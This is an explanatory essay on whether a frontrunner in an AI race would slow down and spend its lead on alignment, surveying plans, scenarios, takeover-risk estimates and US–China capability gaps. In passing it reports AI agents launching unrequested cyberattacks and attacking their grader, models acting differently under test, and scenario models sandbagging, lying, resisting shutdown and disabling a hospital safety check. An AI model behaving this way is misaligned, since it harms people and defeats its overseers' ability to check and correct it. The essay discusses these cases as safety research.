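# Would the Frontrunner in an AI Race Spend Its Lead on Alignment?

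## What would it mean to spend a lead on alignment?

In an AI race, companies and the countries that host them compete to build the most capable AI systems. The frontrunner, or leader, is the company or country with the most capable AI, and its lead is the time that the nearest follower would need to reach the frontrunner's present capability. Under many plans for getting through such a race safely, a leader that is far enough ahead could slow its capability work for a while, use the time to make its systems trustworthy, and still be in front at the end. People who write about AI call this spending the lead, or sometimes "burning" it.

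### What the time is for

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. This is hard partly because developers don't write each behaviour into a modern AI model, as they do with ordinary software. Training produces a model made of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell what its aims are by reading them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared training to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that emerges.

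One alignment failure occurred in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage.

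Vetting means testing and examining a system before anyone deploys it, whether by the developer or an outsider. The obvious method is to give the model tasks and watch what it does, but some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Amodei likened questioning a model about deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is obviously unreliable, though not useless. He hoped to develop interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, into a "brain scan" for lies, power-seeking and other faults. This is slow because he also wanted to limit the scan's use in training. If developers train a model to pass the scan, it is no longer an independent check, and even using it repeatedly to guide training gradually makes it less useful.

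Vetting and alignment are separate jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts risk assessment in one chapter and building trustworthy systems in another. A leader could spend months on vetting, find a serious fault, and have no way to fix it.

The first and largest stage of making a model is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Further training then shapes its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions over others. After that, a company can use the model internally, sell it, or both.

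Internal use has become the urgent part because AI models now do some of the work of developing better models, which is called automated AI research. When each generation speeds up development of the next, researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason. Two months earlier, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned of a real risk that capabilities would outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems.

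The value of a month's lead depends on how fast AI is advancing and how capable models already are. If automation makes capability grow three times as fast while safety research keeps its old speed, safety researchers get a third of the time at each level of capability. Automation could also speed up safety research, as the companies hope, but then much depends on whether the models doing that research are trustworthy. Early months are also a poor substitute for later ones. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree; studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal about alignment from current models. If he is right, the useful time to slow down is after models are capable enough to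 learn from and before people hand further AI development over to them.

### The claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for spending a lead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought controlling AI systems much smarter than people was an unsolved but solvable problem, and one that could easily go wrong during an "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress he expected once AI automated AI research. In the chapter on rivalry with China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a healthy lead would give the United States and its allies "room to maneuver", including the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead to get safety right. They might delay for some months in the middle of the explosion, or put a large fraction of their computing power into alignment research.

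He did not expect a leader with a rival close behind to spend its lead on alignment. In that case, he thought, fear of China's progress would almost certainly drive the United States through the intelligence explosion as fast as it could go. So his claim is about what a comfortable lead makes possible, and it assumes that the people in charge would want to use the lead that way.

Amodei's 2025 essay applied the idea to interpretability. If democracies had a clear lead as they approached very powerful AI, he wrote, "we may be able to 'spend' a portion of that lead" to strengthen interpretability before going further. He thought "even a 1- or 2-year lead" might determine whether a working interpretability scan existed in time, and he believed well-enforced controls on chip exports to China could provide such a lead. If the United States and China reached very powerful AI at the same time, he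 expected geopolitical incentives to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

Amodei was less hopeful in a footnote to the same passage. He called himself "quite skeptical" that any slowdown to address risk was possible, even among companies within democratic countries, given the economic value of AI. He thought only truly compelling evidence of danger would make it "just barely possible", and he did not think such evidence existed at the time. This is in tension with the main text, because those same companies held the lead he wanted democracies to spend, and somebody would have to persuade or compel them to spend it.

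### Four conditions

Four conditions must hold for the claim to work in practice. The leader must have a lead and be able to measure it. It must be able to expect to keep the lead long enough to spend part of it without a rival overtaking. It must choose to spend that part on safety, and the time must be enough for the work. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. If, purely for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 41% of the time.

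A lead is harder to measure than the definition suggests. An American company's nearest follower may be another American company, while a government may care only about the nearest foreign one, so the same model can give its maker a short lead and its country a longer one. Rivals also keep unfinished models private, so a company may not know how far ahead it is. If it is nine months ahead but believes it is two months ahead, it will presumably act as if its lead were two months.

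A lead's security has little to do with its size. Aschenbrenner's chapter describes how a follower could erase a long lead by theft. He thought someone could pass on the main algorithmic ideas in an hour's conversation. Whoever copies the weights of an automated AI researcher has the researcher itself. A thief less cautious than the original developer could then move through the intelligence explosion faster and come out ahead. A slower and cheaper way to close the gap is distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

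Spending a lead on safety competes with using it for other things, such as revenue and military power. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive, so he argued that treaties would be unstable because the temptation to race ahead would be too great. A leader considering a pause on its own would feel that temptation too, which partly undermines his own argument. He would have to answer that a long lead leaves some months to spare. This is plausible, but it only helps if the leader believes it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally.

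A company that decides to slow down must also decide how to use the time. When Anthropic made temporary changes of pace in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the additional time for serious preventative controls, which he said still seemed to be missing.

Informed people disagree widely about whether the time would be enough. Amodei believed that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. If he is right, a leader could spend its entire lead on alignment and still not make the risk very small.

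The lead only has to cover the alignment research that would otherwise come too late. We can estimate how much that might be based on Amodei's 2025 forecasts. He was willing to bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, and he thought very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If AI came that early, the scan would be three to nine years late, and the lead would be only one or two years. That would give researchers time to improve the scan, but probably not enough to make it reliable. Amodei thought partial progress would still help, since each advance in interpretability makes some faults easier to find.

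### A nine-month lead, worked through

Suppose a leader is nine months ahead, measured at the follower's ordinary rate of progress, and stops all capability work for four months to do safety work. If the follower moves at *s* times its ordinary speed during the pause, it makes 4*s* months of progress, so the leader resumes with a lead of 9 − 4*s* months.

| Follower during the pause | Ground it covers | Lead left |
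| --- | --- | --- |
| Slows to half speed | 2 months | 7 months |
| Keeps its speed | 4 months | 5 months |
| Speeds up by half | 6 months | 3 months |
| Doubles its speed | 8 months | 1 month |

A follower moving at two and a quarter times its ordinary speed catches up on the day the pause ends. The last column overstates the leader's remaining lead in the bottom rows because it converts the remaining distance into time at the follower's ordinary speed. A follower that stays at double speed closes the final month's gap in two weeks. If the follower steals the leader's weights, the formula no longer applies and the lead is gone.

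A follower may speed up because it has more money or chips, or because its own research becomes automated. In the last case, the true lead was less than nine months from the start. Suppose the follower is two months away from a level at which its research triples in speed. It needs two months to reach that level and a third of the remaining seven months to close the gap, so the true lead is about four months and ten days. After a four-month pause, about ten days remain.

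The top row, where the follower slows to half speed, represents a follower that had been copying the leader. If half of its progress came from studying and distilling the leader's newest models, it slows down when the leader stops producing them, and a four-month pause shortens the lead by only two months. There is some reason to expect this effect. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that one Chinese model, Yi-34B, had essentially the architecture of Meta's openly released Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But the slowdown may come late, because a follower nine months behind still has older releases to learn from and can continue at full speed until it has used them up. Copying alone cannot take it past the leader.

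The leader could also slow down instead of stopping completely. If it works at half the follower's ordinary speed for four months and the follower doesn't change pace, the leader makes two months of progress while the follower makes four. The leader therefore spends two months of its lead and has seven left. This is closer to what people mean by pacing, deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping it.

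### Delaying a release, delaying training, moving people

A company that says it is "slowing down" may be delaying a release or delaying training. Delaying a release costs revenue and allows more vetting, but capability work can continue, and the unreleased model can help build its successor. The lead may even grow, since followers have no new model to distil. Delaying training does spend the lead, because the next model arrives later. But the lead usually shrinks by less than the length of the delay, since researchers can keep running smaller experiments in the meantime and recover some of the lost time.

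Moving staff and computing power to safety work is the only one of these acts that directly produces more alignment research. A company can do this without postponing anything, but its lead then shrinks because its capability work slows. If it instead postpones a training run and moves nobody, the delay produces no additional safety work.

Press reports often confuse delaying a model's training with delaying its release. When Anthropic delayed a pretraining run in November 2026, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week hold on the public release of its latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported the training delay correctly but also called it a pause in the release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*,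 distinguished the training delay from a separate pause in releases and from the transfer of technical staff to safety work.

A company can also hold a new model back from its own researchers by imposing a waiting period, a set time after training during which nobody may use the model to build better ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) pointed out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that this slows progress less than it sounds (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). Research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

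## How many months do the proposals assume, and would they be enough?

Proposals for slowing down to work on alignment assume anything from almost no time to about ten years. The differences depend mostly on who slows down. Writers who picture one company acting alone assume a few months, while those who hope for years are mostly counting on governments to step in or rivals to slow down too. All of these numbers are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the experts disagree about how much time alignment needs.

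### What each plan assumes

Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI strategy, made an early proposal in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He called it a "nearcast", an exercise in asking what people should do if extremely powerful AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. In it, a fictional company called Magma has to align such an AI. Karnofsky suggested ways Magma could use its time, such as learning to read and alter a model's internal states, or training deliberately limited models that are less useful but also less dangerous. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a later essay, called lists like his insufficient for the stakes, while granting that they were probably never intended as full plans.

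*Situational Awareness* gives six months as an example of a delay during the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead is two years, and he sees no margin for safety in a lead of two months. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it is three times as long as a two-month lead, so a leader two months ahead could not follow his plan.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a leader in exactly that position. In one of its two endings, "slowdown," an American company spends its two-month lead over a Chinese rival.

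In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by how much political will exists. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In plan B the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading company to use its own lead of two to nine months. Under plan D the company has little interest in safety, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power and almost no extra time. Under plan E hardly anyone makes an effort. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. He thought most effort should go into plans C and D.

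The longest delay is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also called "Plan A". It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one (*First look*, 2026). Greenblatt and Larsen also wrote a rough alignment roadmap to go with the scenario. It covers a world without such a deal, where a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead.

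| Plan | Time | Who provides it | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Situational Awareness* | 6 months, from a lead of about 2 years | Democracies ahead of China | Extra assurance during the intelligence explosion |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2 months | The leading company | Replacing a misaligned model |
| Greenblatt, plan A | 10 years | International cooperation | Extensive safety work and slow, controlled progress |
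| Greenblatt, plan B | 1–3 years | US government | A focused safety effort |
| Greenblatt, plan C | 2–9 months | The leading company | Work on misalignment, then a quick handoff |
| Greenblatt, plan D | Almost none | Nobody | Whatever a small team can manage |
| Alignment roadmap | Most of a 1–12 month lead | The leading company | Making AI systems fit for handoff |
| Amodei | 1–2 years | Companies and governments together | Alignment work before models reach critical capability |
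| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | About 10 years | A US–China deal | Alignment research with AI labour |

Much of the time in this table would come from coordination, not from one company's lead. Amodei, for example, argued that a coordinated strategy would provide an "extra year or two" without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. The ten-year plans also depend on everyone slowing down. A company acting alone has a year at most, and much less in most of these plans.

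The decade in *AI 2040* also doesn't come from an estimate of how long alignment takes. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why it doesn't ask for longer. The biggest risk of going slowly is that the deal falls apart, and he pointed out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Another risk is that a country cheats. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Training also gets cheaper every year, so a few scattered supercomputers might eventually be enough to build something dangerous. These risks suggest that people would have a decade or two to make use of such a deal. If alignment turned out to need fifty years, the deal probably wouldn't last long enough.

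### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

The leader in *AI 2027* is a fictional American company, OpenBrain. At the start of the story its competitors are three to nine months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a model better than any human at AI research, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 was doing those tasks badly on purpose and the noise interfered.

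This evidence is circumstantial. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model, and the two endings diverge here. In one the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The leader's choice therefore depends on two people changing their minds. After the vote to slow down, events move quickly:

- October 2027: OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. By questioning isolated copies and comparing their answers, they catch the model lying about its research. The company shuts it down and goes back to an older model.
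- November: OpenBrain trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can follow. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without people noticing.
- December: The lead is gone. OpenBrain and DeepCent have models of similar capability.
- January 2028: Hundreds more alignment researchers have joined, and they use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is both transparent and aligned. It is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.
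- February: Safer-3 speeds up research 200 times, and DeepCent's model 150 times.
- April: OpenBrain has superintelligence. Some of its staff beg for more time to check it, but DeepCent is close behind and the company continues.

OpenBrain takes about three months to get from the vote to an aligned model, which is longer than its two-month lead. It gets back in front because the President effectively shuts down the five trailing American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent down, by about 40% in February. Without this help, OpenBrain would have used up its whole lead and probably fallen behind.

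Spending the lead also makes only the leader's AI trustworthy. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it can't risk falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work. The American superintelligence then bargains with a misaligned Chinese one, which gets a share of the resources in space.

*AI 2027* says that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and that a real company could very plausibly fail to catch a model like Agent-4. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in this ending and regarded only the other ending as realistic. MIRI is a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), compared the slowdown to a hail mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. He thought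 the ending was made to turn out well to show that success was possible in theory.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* also called the assumption of a single frontrunner with rivals three or more months behind "very wrong", because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so close together.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, uses a smaller gap. It came out of a research training programme, with help from the team behind *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain enters 2027 only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent is more than six months behind, though it soon steals an OpenBrain model.

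No company in this story voluntarily pauses capability work. NeuroMorph comes closest, after its model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. It takes the model off the market, raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, and retrains. NeuroMorph can't rule out that the new version is misaligned in a way that is harder to detect, but starts using it internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 only when the President orders it to, and within weeks the United States has fallen behind China.

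The smaller lead is only part of the explanation. In another major change from *AI 2027*, Agent-4 resists being shut down and helps Chinese hackers steal it. Alignment is also slightly easier, and the government is somewhat more competent. Having close rivals does help in one way here, because the President can shut down the most capable American model and still have a fairly good one, made by Elaris. If a single company had a long lead, the government would have no such substitute.

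### A roadmap for a company one to twelve months ahead

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is for a company in roughly the position of plan C. They assume that its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they also assume the leaders are biased towards going ahead and will accept a large risk to improve their chances of winning. They describe the roadmap as a very rough draft, closer to research notes than a finished plan.

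The first phase, preparation, is already under way and lasts until AI makes labour in AI research about three times as productive. Before then, models are too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research.

Once models pass that level, the company has to reduce risk while it continues to build better ones. A model might now pretend to be aligned while working against its developers, and be capable enough to do serious damage. But models are also becoming very useful for safety research, so the company should have them do as much of it as possible. It should also try to gain more time. For example, it could demonstrate dangers to governments so that they become more willing to make sacrifices for a slowdown, or use AI to develop ways of verifying an international agreement.

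The pause begins when the company has a model capable enough for a handoff, whether or not anyone can trust it yet. Such a model can at least automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. The company then stops increasing its models' general capabilities and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and good enough at safety work to take charge of it.

At the handoff, people let AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, along with managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen want people to do this deliberately, at a definite time. They recommend it as soon as the systems are capable and trustworthy enough, because AI systems will then manage the intelligence explosion better than people, who are much slower.

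The company has to keep part of its lead because the race continues after the handoff. The AI systems in charge must build more capable successors and keep them trustworthy while rivals try to catch up. If they find an alignment method that takes little extra time or compute, they can give it to the rivals. If the method takes a lot more of either, rivals in a hurry won't adopt it, and the leader will need time to stay ahead of them or find a way to stop them. If the company had used up its lead before the handoff, its AI systems would have to choose between skimping on alignment and letting a rival overtake them.

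Even if a company follows this plan, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. A lead of months doesn't give the company enough time or labour to reach a high degree of safety. It will sometimes have to go ahead when the risk is substantial, because holding back would leave the outcome to a less careful rival. It also won't have time to estimate the risk with much confidence.

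They expect real companies to do worse than this. They guess that companies will push capability past the point where they should have paused, but will also put off any deliberate handoff because they want to keep people involved. Eventually the people become too slow to follow what is happening, and the AI systems are in charge without anyone having decided to hand over control.

The roadmap's most extreme option for spending the lead is called "self immolation". The leader stops improving its models, lets its rivals overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can pass on to whoever reaches the handoff first. This would also show governments that the company is serious. Greenblatt and Larsen find it quite plausible that people will later see this as the obviously moral choice, but they expect chief executives to push strongly against it. They admit that rivals might not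 manage to use the research, but warn that a company could find this a convenient excuse for staying in the race.

### Pausing early or late

The roadmap puts the pause late because a month of safety work should achieve more then. By that point, the company would have better AI helpers, and its researchers could study a model close to the ones they are worried about. Amodei favoured a slowdown in 2026 but not in 2023 for the second of these reasons. But he wanted the extra time before models reached critical levels of capability, which is probably earlier than the roadmap's pause.

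A late pause requires the company to build the dangerous model first, which makes sense only if the risk on the way there is fairly low. Greenblatt and Larsen would pause sooner if the company's precautions were likely to fail before that point. Otherwise they would accept some danger earlier in exchange for more time at the end. In *AI 2027*, this danger is large. By the time OpenBrain has grounds to pause, Agent-4 is already running the company's cybersecurity and planning to align its successor to itself.

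A late pause also has to be timed well while progress is faster than ever. If AI is speeding up research 70 times, as Agent-4 does, a company that notices a threshold one week late has already passed it by about sixteen months of progress at the old pace.

Amodei's fears for the near future are a reason to slow down earlier. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that saves its whole lead for the period just before handoff would use none of it to reduce this earlier risk.

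An early pause may also use up little of the lead. If a Chinese follower depends mainly on leaked American models and algorithms, it slows down when the leader does, and the roadmap calls such a slowdown "basically free". In that case, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest, American companies might match the speed at which China would advance by itself. A leader several years ahead could take both kinds of pause, but the roadmap describes a lead that long as unlikely for a company in plan C.

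The AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause for a different reason. Lifland wrote in December 2026 that the best course was to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he wrote, the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

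This doesn't really contradict the roadmap, which is meant for a world without a deal. If the lead is a fixed number of months, it makes sense to save most of them for when they can do the most good. But if pausing now has a reasonable chance of producing an agreement that lasts for years, the months it takes could be very well spent. So the best time to pause depends partly on politics, especially on whether China would respond.

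### Is a few months, or a year or two, enough?

Greenblatt has given some of the most explicit estimates of how much a lead would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. In early 2026, responding to an essay by Amodei, he put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, he thought the chance would be perhaps 20%, which he still considered high. He expected the risk to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but he didn't think such a lead was likely.

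Together with the figures he gave for his plans, these figures put the risk at 75% with almost no effort, 20% with a three-month lead, and 7% with ten years and international cooperation. The first drop is 55 percentage points and the second only 13, but the three months probably don't account for all of the first drop. A company that would spend three months on safety presumably also has careful leaders and a serious safety team, which would help even without a pause. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much a careless company would gain if somebody forced it to wait three months.

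The 20% is also hard to reconcile with the roadmap's statement that takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of plan C. Larsen may be more pessimistic than Greenblatt, or the statement may mean that takeover is more likely than any other single outcome but still less than 50% likely. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. These people work closely together and have seen much the same evidence, so if their estimates still differ this much, nobody should treat any single estimate as precise.

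Some of the dispute between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is about the goal. Amodei wanted to reduce the risk greatly, and halving a 40% risk would arguably count. Lifland wanted to make the risk very small, which to him meant knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and he didn't think people were only a year or two away from that. Both could be right, because a two-year slowdown could be well worth having and still leave an unacceptable risk.

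But they also disagree about how much AI can help. Optimists reply that a month of research by very capable AI systems is worth far more than a month of research by people. *AI 2040* itself relies on this. In that scenario, countries stop making AI more capable in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as top human geniuses, and billions of these AI systems then work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten describes this as tens of billions of researcher-years of work. Lifland said he had already taken into account the companies' plans for using AI in safety research, which he called "nebulous".

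A simple calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment would take people ten years (120 months) without AI help. Let *m* be the factor by which AI speeds up the work it can do, and *h* the share of the work that still has to go at human speed, such as checking whether a proposed solution makes sense. The work then takes 120 × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*m*) months. The values of 20 and 70 for *m* are the speed-ups of Safer-1 and Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

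| Speed-up from AI | If AI speeds up everything | If a tenth stays at human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 months | 120 months |
| 3 times | 40 months | 48 months |
| 20 times | 6 months | 17 months |
| 70 times | Under 2 months | 14 months |

If AI speeds up everything 20 times, a decade of research fits into the nine months at the top of plan C's range. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, that tenth alone takes a year, however good the AI systems are. Even with the rest sped up 20 times, people could do less than 3% of the work at their own pace if it had to be finished in nine months. So the optimists are relying on people having very little to check, as well as on fast AI systems.

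Greenblatt and Larsen expect checking to limit progress. They think that models more capable than the ones at their pause might not produce more usable safety research, because the company would have to hold the models back until people had understood the results. Mowshowitz quotes a more basic objection from Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects that people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. If Soares is right, more AI labour would mostly produce wrong answers faster. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he doubts that people would listen to it.

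Some work may take years even with a great deal of AI labour. The roadmap discusses whole brain emulation, or running a human mind on a computer, so that people could supervise AI at AI speed. It gives a very uncertain estimate that developing this would take three to five years with an enormous effort, which makes the idea almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

A leader with more computing power than its rivals could try to gain more time for safety work. Greenblatt suggested that democracies could use only as much computing power for capability work as their adversary does, and put the rest into safety. This would greatly increase the resources for safety work, but he warned that it might not add much time. When AI is automating its own development, progress may be so fast that even cutting the computing power for capability work to a fifth or a tenth would slow it only moderately.

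If human checking is the main limit, though, choosing a slower model that people can understand delays the work less than the drop in speed suggests. In the table, going from a 70-fold to a 20-fold speed-up makes the work take three and a half times as long if AI does everything, but only about 30% longer if a tenth of the work stays at human speed. OpenBrain makes this trade when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1. People may also need to do less checking if they can follow the model's reasoning, in which case the less capable model could even finish first.

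## How large are the leads, and why do they rarely feel secure?

Greenblatt's plan C assumes that the leading company is two to nine months ahead. Real leads between companies are probably near the bottom of that range. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. In the same passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

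### Between the top American companies

It is often unclear which American company is ahead. Arena is a well-known ranking in which people vote on which model gives the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The points are modelled on chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means it would win about 53% of the time, a difference voters would barely notice. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic, which would beat them about 58% and 61% of the time.

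Votes like these probably make the companies look closer than they are. If two models both answer an everyday question well, a voter can't tell which one would do better at a week of research.

The leader also changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of record-holder since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an average of one every three or four months. A company that plans to spend its lead at a decisive moment therefore can't be sure it will be ahead when that moment comes.

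The nearest follower isn't always American. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

### Between the United States and China

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026), while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, and two of them were not public.

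In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model, released in June, with older American ones. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it matched an Anthropic model released only four months earlier.

Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead and that it had beaten leading American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). Five days later, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a very different result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company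 network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. In another test, the best American models worked out how to run any code they liked on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The two reports are compatible because a model can be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at hacking.

The newest overall figure is from AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Because that model is Chinese, the figure also gives a rough idea of the gap between the countries. The gap was larger in cyber skills, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI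 models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Date | Who is behind | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
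| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The 2026 figures range from three to eight months, but they don't show whether the gap is growing, because each source used different tests. News reports also disagree about whether it is growing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the difference in performance had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. That doesn't show how long the lead is, since closing the last 3% on a hard test might take a follower a week or a year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

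### From test scores to months

To calculate a gap in months, evaluators first put all the models on one scale. CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which comes from school and psychological testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

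CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. In the DeepSeek evaluation, those results came from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

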